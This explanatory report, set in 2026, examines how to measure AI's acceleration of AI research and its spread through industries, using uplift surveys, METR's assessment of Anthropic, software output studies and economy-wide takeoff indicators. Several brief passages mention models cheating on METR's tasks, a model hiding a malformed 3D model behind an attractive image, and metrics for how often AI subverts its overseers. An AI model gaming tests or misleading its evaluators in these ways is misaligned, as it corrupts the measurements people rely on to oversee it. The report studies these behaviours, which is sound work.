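It isn't clear what people mean when they report a fourfold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one definition, which is that the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour, including their meetings and thinking. Someone who codes four times as fast with AI might answer "four" without meaning this. If coding took half of their time before AI and the rest of their work is unchanged, their overall uplift is 1.6.

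That matches Greenblatt's estimate of the real increase in labour productivity at the time. Todd calculates that this increase would have made AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a real fourfold increase in productivity would make progress less than twice as fast.

The rise from 2 to 12 is probably better evidence than the figure of 12. If staff exaggerate by about the same factor every time, their real uplift has still grown about sixfold. But people who have just received an impressive new model may exaggerate more than usual.

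### Giving AI whole research projects

Uplift doesn't show whether AI could do research without people. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers intended for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online.

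The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the failures show that an agent can write all of a project's code without producing research that an expert would accept, a distinction that the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. Repeating the exercise every few months with new unpublished papers would show whether that gap is closing.

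*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track a wider range of figures, including how researchers divide their time, how much research money goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. For example, if staff spend less time writing code and more time choosing experiments, that suggests AI has taken over coding but not judgement. Spending is harder to interpret, because a rising share for computing could mean that AI is replacing staff or that experiments have become more expensive.

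Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The second figure would be closer to what matters than the share of code written by AI, but someone would have to divide the credit for each advance between AI and people. If a researcher suggests an idea, Claude tests fifty versions and the researcher notices why one works, there is no obvious way to decide what percentage of the advance came from Claude.

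### Why METR's time horizon stopped being readable

The best-known measure of capability progress is the time horizon, which METR revised in January 2026. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

The trend depends partly on which tasks METR uses. Switching to a new collection of tasks changed the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, and GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. METR considers the new collection an improvement, but doesn't choose tasks by a rigid rule.

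The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new collection would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12.

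By May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. Todd had estimated about 40 hours from the model's other scores, but METR's longest task takes about 30. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR said the group was "increasingly nervous" about its published measurements.

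Cheating by models makes the figures even less certain. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the estimates robust.

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if METR excludes those runs. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues fitted to METR's data, a 70% success rate implies a time horizon about 14 times as long as a 40% rate does.

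The measure was useful for tracking AI's progress from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours. It can't show whether progress sped up again in the second half of 2026, and it never showed what caused progress to speed up.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring all four quantities at one company. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's description of its access, which included about 15 interviews, scores for unreleased models, and records of computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents.

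The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on everything METR saw, most of its staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if it was actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

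METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its researchers attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though they are very uncertain, and they think other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told them that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. If so, Anthropic's Automation Index misses much of the effect, because its 26% figure counts only work that Claude leads.

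Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing material includes forecasts for future models and a breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the research.

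METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's judgement is probably the best available, but most of the case for the 80% figure depends on trusting it.

### Why Anthropic's figures and METR's seem to conflict

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. In November, Robin Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that METR had reported a roughly twofold jump in the rate at which Anthropic improves key metrics, which is compatible with the system card's finding.

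Hanson describes METR's measurement correctly, but it covers acceleration from all causes, while Anthropic's card concerns only the part that comes from AI. If progress became 1.9 times as fast in total and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR got 1.9 because its newer data included models that Anthropic hadn't released yet.

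For some time, AI had been close to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its task-based tests no longer registered further improvement.

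| Estimate of the acceleration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version of that report |
| At least 1.5 | The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026, as Zvi reports it |
| 1.7 | The Claude Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | METR's analysis of AECI scores, including unreleased models |
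| About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | METR's overall judgement, October 2026 |

Differences this small matter because of where Anthropic set its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research.

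On this reading, AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

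The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. The data therefore can't show whether a rule that takes effect at 2 should apply.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Hanson cautions that the twofold jump might be a one-time event, reflect a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning, or show that Anthropic has become better at scoring well on benchmarks. METR shares part of this concern, because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify. It also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

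*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a more specific alternative explanation. OpenAI's models, but not Anthropic's, started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's models went through what looks like much the same acceleration in late 2025, so the change that Epoch AI found across the industry may simply have reached Anthropic a year later. AI agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

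This seems to be the best objection to crediting AI, and it can be tested. If Anthropic has only caught up, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is feeding back into research, the rate should keep increasing, and OpenAI should eventually show another break. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but the public can't examine that evidence.

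The shape of the AECI curve is ambiguous. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump with Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Todd suggested in the spring that Mythos might have come from an unusually large training run. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this being the main explanation, but a one-off jump would still make the trend since October 2025 look steeper than the pace Anthropic can sustain.

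Tadepalli accepts that AI is helping but thinks METR gives it too much credit. Companies also use computing power for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth there. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy the chips to test them. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research computing power increase by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

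It could still be reasonable to call AI the cause, since the company may have bought the extra chips only because AI made them useful. But the distinction matters for policy because, if much of the acceleration needs extra chips, a government could slow it by limiting the computing power companies use for research.

Cotra thinks that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, the uplift to researchers must now be perhaps 10-fold. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the required uplift is the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

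Cotra's argument requires an uplift of about 10. Anthropic's staff report 12, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match, but METR considers their answers very weak evidence. In the spring, staff reported 4 while Greenblatt estimated 1.6. If they still exaggerate as much as his estimate implies, the real uplift is about 5, half of what Cotra's argument requires. The gap could mean that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes, or that Cotra's model is too simple.

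There is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and decent evidence that AI is one of the reasons. The public evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is much weaker. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that conclusion.

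### What the training pauses do to the trend

Several pauses in AI training in 2026 make any recent trend harder to interpret. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models.

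Anthropic's pause overlapped with METR's investigation, and even a short pause can noticeably change a one-year trend. AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart. If a company at that pace stopped improving its models for six weeks, its score would rise by a little over 3 points less that year, and an acceleration of 1.9 would be measured as 1.7.

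A pause in training can also make research appear to speed up. If researchers keep developing ideas during the pause, the first model trained afterward may include several months of improvements. Anyone who measured from the end of the pause would see a burst of progress, even if research had continued at the same speed.

Public scores also leave out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI, for example, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so the model doesn't appear in charts of released systems. To tell a pause from a slowdown in research, outside evaluators would need to know when each company stopped and restarted training, and how its unreleased models scored.

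## Measuring AI's effect industry by industry

Faster progress at AI companies reaches other industries in four stages: AI becomes able to do some of an industry's work, firms start using it, they produce more, and their customers benefit. An industry can take years to move from one stage to the next, so each stage needs its own indicator. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Stage | Best indicator | Usual delay after the stage before | What it misses |
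|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | Share of real paid jobs that AI completes as well as a professional | Weeks after a model's release | Cost, and work that depends on other people |
| Firms use it | Share of work that involves AI, from usage records | Months to a few years | Whether the use achieves anything |
| Firms produce more | Finished products or services per worker, adjusted for quality | About a year in software, longer where firms need machines or permits | Whether anyone wants the extra output |
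| Customers gain | Lower prices, shorter waits, better results | Months for an app, about a decade for a drug | Benefits that nobody records |

A sector wave should count as underway only when output has clearly sped up and customers have started to gain. A new model can improve test scores in law, coding and medicine at once, so scores alone can't show that one industry is changing before another. AI use can rise simply because managers demand it. Output can also grow without benefiting customers if firms produce more of something nobody wants.

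If each stage follows the last by a year, though, nobody could confirm a wave until three years after AI became able to do the work, so test scores and usage are still useful as early warnings.

### A company that tried to double its output

Software has the best evidence on all four stages. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the product.

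*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes in the output of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1 is about 1.18). Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

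Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, the main estimate was that AI had increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. But developers chose how much to use AI, and the most productive ones may have used it more, so it is uncertain how much of the doubling in pull requests at this company was due to AI.

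The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of features and bug fixes increased. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review became the new bottleneck. The company's pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Once a person had started reviewing them, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to merge than others.

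Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out problems that take years to appear. The study also didn't measure whether customers got a better product.

This company was an unusually good place for AI to succeed, because it paid for as much AI as its developers wanted and had a lot of new code. When developers adopted AI, pull requests rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. An industry that depends on old systems may gain less from the same tools. This could also help explain why METR's early 2025 trial, on mature projects, found that AI slowed developers down.

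### From code to products people use

Code that passes review still has to become a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The study covers autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

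Demirer and colleagues matched each new AI user with a developer who had been about as active at the same time a year earlier. Comparing AI users with people who appeared not to use AI would have been risky, because some of those people might have been using it privately.

People may also try a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on activity, and the other was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%. Activity rose 109% after people adopted interactive AI agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that increase.

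With all three kinds of AI tool, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

The table shows the same pattern for two of the tools separately. The middle column comes from a simple model of a production chain, explained below.

| What developers produced | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
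|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | Starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

In the model, each step combines the work arriving from the previous step with human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. If human effort stays the same and the incoming work grows x-fold, the output of a step grows by a factor of

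(0.75/x³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where 0.75 is the estimated weight of the incoming work. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives 1.54 for files, and putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits. After five steps, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Autocomplete already gets close to that limit. Agents can exceed it because they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests.

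The researchers chose two numbers to match five results, and they call the model highly stylised, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. The measured fall from 228% to 10% is much better evidence than the exact elasticity.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new Android apps had been falling but recovered somewhat.

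Use of new apps and extensions didn't rise with their supply. Downloads of each month's new Android apps over their first three months were roughly stable, as were ratings of new iPhone apps, while downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

The researchers conclude that customers aren't getting better-matched apps either, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share passing the ten-rating mark fell from 21% to 14%, the number passing would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. So more apps may be finding a small audience even though most new ones fail. Ratings also measure use only indirectly.

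New apps may be worse, or people may have trouble finding the good ones. It may also be too early to tell, since the data cover little more than a year of coding agents. And they leave out software that firms build for their own use, where some of the largest benefits could be.

By the spring of 2026, coding had accelerated strongly and the output of finished software modestly, but there was no clear gain for the public. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer advised firms to look at where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. In software, people increasingly spend that time reviewing code and finding users.

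### Tests on paid work

Other industries have better evidence on what AI can do than on what it has changed. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of tasks (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*).

A few weeks earlier, the best AI had completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them and earned over $140,000. People decide whether a client would accept the AI's work by comparing it with the professional's.

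The two results differ so much because GDPval tests AI on self-contained office tasks, while many of the freelance projects require several files that fit together. An AI system might write a good report about a house but fail to produce a floor plan, a 3D model and pictures that all show the same rooms.

Scores on the freelance test have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 10 November, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best model scored 21.3%, so the latest jump comes from a single system. The test has 240 projects, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

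Part of the longer rise comes from better software around the models. By July, the models could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

Fable 5's budget of up to $150 per project matters for adoption. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, or about $360 at 41.3%. The projects paid roughly $580 on average, but half paid $200 or less, according to Scale AI, which helped create the test. The real cost would be lower when the AI finished early, but checking which results were acceptable would add to it.

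Checking AI's work can't easily be left to AI. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed.

Success rates on these projects didn't fall as the projects got longer, and MIT FutureTech's curve for written work was similarly flat. AI still couldn't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music. A time horizon measured on software is therefore little help in predicting when AI will be able to do an architect's work.

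Even a score near 100% wouldn't mean AI had taken over whole occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and adjust when they change their minds.

Later versions of GDPval can be harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks models against each other, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. These ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

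### Who uses AI

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of job they resemble. In its first edition, in February 2025, computer and mathematical work made up 37% of them, which fits an early wave in software. But a field's share can fall while its use of Claude rises. If coding conversations doubled and all others tripled, coding's share would drop from 37% to 28%, which could be mistaken for a decline in use by programmers. The index also covers only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers.

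Surveys of firms avoid that problem, but their results depend on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether they use it in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so joining the two series would show a jump in AI use that came from the change in wording.

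With the new question, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. That is about 6 percentage points a year, which is steady growth rather than an obvious wave. The figure counts a firm as a user whether one employee tries AI once a fortnight or every employee depends on it. The share of working hours in each industry that involves AI would be a more useful measure.

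People have adopted AI faster than firms have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53% of the population has adopted generative AI. Yet in a 2026 working paper described in Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, eight in ten senior executives said AI had had no effect on their organisation's employment or productivity. Executives may miss small gains, or their staff may use AI in ways that save time without producing more.

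Cost also keeps firms from using AI where it works. Building a system to inspect one bakery's bread, for example, may cost more than paying the baker to look at it. Krass reports a study of computer vision, which lets AI interpret images. It found that the work firms would find worth automating this way accounts for less than 4% of US pay.

### Support, law, medicine and freight

The evidence for most industries is thinner than for software, and the useful measures differ.

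| Industry | Output to measure | Gain for customers | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Problems solved per paid hour | Less time until a problem is solved for good | Cases that need someone with authority to decide |
| Law | Cases or contracts completed per lawyer | Lower total fees and faster results | Courts, opposing lawyers and liability |
| Health care | Patients treated per hour of staff time | Shorter waits and better health | Physical care, trials and regulation |
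| Freight | Goods moved per hour of human work | Cheaper and faster deliveries | Permits, new vehicles and loading |

AI's effects should show up first in customer support, because each conversation is a small, complete task and the customer knows within minutes whether it helped. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that support staff solved about 15% more problems an hour when AI suggested replies. The study used a much older system, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now. Companies that replace their staff with chatbots also have to count customers who give up. If a chatbot ends twice as many conversations but half of those customers call again, the number of ended conversations greatly overstates the company's gain.

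In law, AI capability is further behind, judging by MIT FutureTech's ratings. Hourly billing also makes the later stages harder to measure. If AI cuts the work on a contract from ten hours to four, the client pays the firm 60% less. Measuring output by revenue would then show a decline, even though the firm produced the same contract.

A hospital could also gain from AI without treating more people. If AI saves a doctor an hour of paperwork a day, the doctor could see more patients, spend longer with each one or go home earlier. Only extra patients would raise the usual measure of output, although longer appointments might do more for health. Waiting times and health therefore need separate measures.

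Freight is the furthest from a wave, judging by the slight rise in lorry drivers that Noah Smith noted. But driver numbers are an imperfect guide, because technology can increase the number of people doing a job. Krass notes that satellite navigation made driving easier and helped create far more Uber and Lyft drivers than there are taxi drivers. The number of miles lorries drive with no one inside would be a better early sign, though even that could look unimportant for a long time. If driverless lorries covered 0.1% of all lorry miles and their share doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to reach 10%.

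### What employment figures can show

If AI were replacing people, it might affect young workers first, because firms can stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. In an August 2026 update to their Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

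A 19% gap is measured relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. If employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and grew by 11% in the comparison group, the gap would be 19%.

Remote work is a rival explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI mostly happen at a computer, so people can often do them from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Comparing exposed jobs that stayed in the office with those that moved home would help test this. If AI is the main cause, the gap should appear in both groups and widen as AI improves, whereas it should be much smaller in the office jobs if the main cause is remote work.

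Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, but this result and Stanford's could both be right. Suppose a fifth of graduates would normally work in highly exposed jobs and 19% of those jobs disappeared. This would affect about 4% of graduates. If three-quarters of them found other work or returned to university, unemployment would rise by only about one percentage point. Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in the graduate job market, but weaker evidence against a loss of jobs in a few occupations.

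Freelance work should respond to AI faster than ordinary employment, because clients can reconsider their hiring with every project. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on the website Upwork, up to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT arrived. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings predicted who got hired less well than before, while price predicted it better.

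The fall is modest, but when the data ended, the best AI could complete only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The study is worth repeating now that the score is ten times as high. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from optimistic findings, but this one is compatible with the fall, since clients can buy more AI-related work while buying less of what they bought before.

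Whether employment rises or falls also depends on which tasks AI takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that if automation removes the easiest tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise, so wages rise and fewer people do it. If automation removes the hardest tasks, more people can do the job and wages fall. An occupation can therefore gain workers even when AI has a large effect on it.

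Robin Hanson proposes looking at programmers' total pay, meaning their number multiplied by their wages. He argues on Overcoming Bias that it should have risen noticeably if AI had made programmers much more productive, and that it hasn't. This assumes that customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper. Suppose programmers become twice as productive, the price of software halves and wages stay the same. If customers then buy four times as much, total pay doubles. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, it falls by about 30%. So total pay can stay the same even when productivity has risen.

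One of Hanson's readers adds that the value of coding agents has been obvious to many engineers for only about a year, and that most firms haven't yet completed a full round of hiring plans and pay reviews. This is a fair reason to wait, but it weakens with each year that total pay stays flat.

### Whether AI revenue has levelled off

Hanson also claimed in November 2026, without giving figures, that AI firms' revenue from customers had plateaued far below what could justify their spending. Most reported revenue figures are run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

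| Time | Company | Reported annual rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion | The company's chief financial officer |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | Reuters, citing an unnamed source |
| Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | Over $40 billion | Press reports |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | Axios, citing unnamed sources |

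None of these figures is audited. Run rates also make a growing company look larger than its accounts do. If monthly revenue rises evenly from $1 billion in January to $5 billion in December, the company's revenue for the year is $36 billion, but its December run rate is $60 billion.

Taken at face value, the figures show no plateau up to September. But they also imply that OpenAI's revenue rate rose by about 75% in under seven weeks, after taking more than seven months to double. Sales may have accelerated, or the two reports may have counted revenue differently. Audited accounts would settle that, but they arrive months late. Hanson could still be right about October and November. Revenue can also grow quickly without covering the cost of chips and data centres.

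Even accurate revenue figures mainly measure how much firms use AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Output, measured in pull requests per developer, rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. If other firms are similar, AI revenue could rise sharply long before any industry produces much more.

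Revenue can also understate what customers gain, because people often value a product at more than they pay for it. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. Stanford HAI reports an estimate of $172 billion a year for generative AI in the United States by early 2026, or about $500 per person. Even if that is roughly right, it is a national total that isn't broken down by industry.

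## Looking for a takeoff in economy-wide statistics

If AI transforms enough industries, national statistics should eventually show it. These figures are a good test of the claim that AI will speed up the economy as a whole. They can't show which industry changed first, and a wave limited to software would barely affect them because of bottlenecks.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) proposed tests for whether progress in computing was about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. He defines a singularity as the point when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

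The tests come from a model in which people work alongside machines that keep improving. Output growth is

α × growth in capital, including its quality + (1 − α) × growth in labour

where α is capital's share of income, the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. Suppose capital grows by 15% a year on this measure and labour doesn't grow. Output then grows by 6% a year if capital's share is 40%, and by 12% if it is 80%. Faster growth also pays for more machines, which raises growth again.

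When machines get cheaper, capital's share of income rises only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Firms then buy so many more machines that their total spending on machines rises. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year, Nordhaus found that growth exploded after about 70 years.

The results in the table come from drafts with data up to about 2015.

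| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Does Stanford's tracker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, because estimates are close to 1 | No, because current estimates are hard to get and interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but slow | Yes |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative | No, because the ratio could also fall |
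| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Positive, but slow | Yes |
| More productivity growth is missing from official statistics | Negative | No, because regular estimates are hard to find |

Nordhaus tentatively concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In an earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how long the two positive trends would take to matter. Capital's share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation, in 2100, give or take 20 years. Computers and software would need more than a century to become dominant.

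These dates deserve little weight, because a straight-line projection leaves out the acceleration he was trying to detect. If capital's share started at 40% and rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take 85 years to reach 80%. If the annual rise itself grew by 10% a year, it would take only 24.

A participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought the tests were some evidence against an early singularity, but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one. They also objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy.

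### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents twelve US indicators in the spirit of Nordhaus's tests. The lab launched this Takeoff Tracker in June 2026 and updates it monthly. The lab defines "takeoff" as explosive growth driven by AI, so the tracker is designed to detect an impact takeoff and could miss a capability takeoff.

The lab disagrees with Nordhaus about the ratio of capital to output, which he expected to rise. It could rise if companies build many machines before AI raises output much. But if machines could do all the work and kept improving, each would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. A change in either direction could therefore fit a takeoff.

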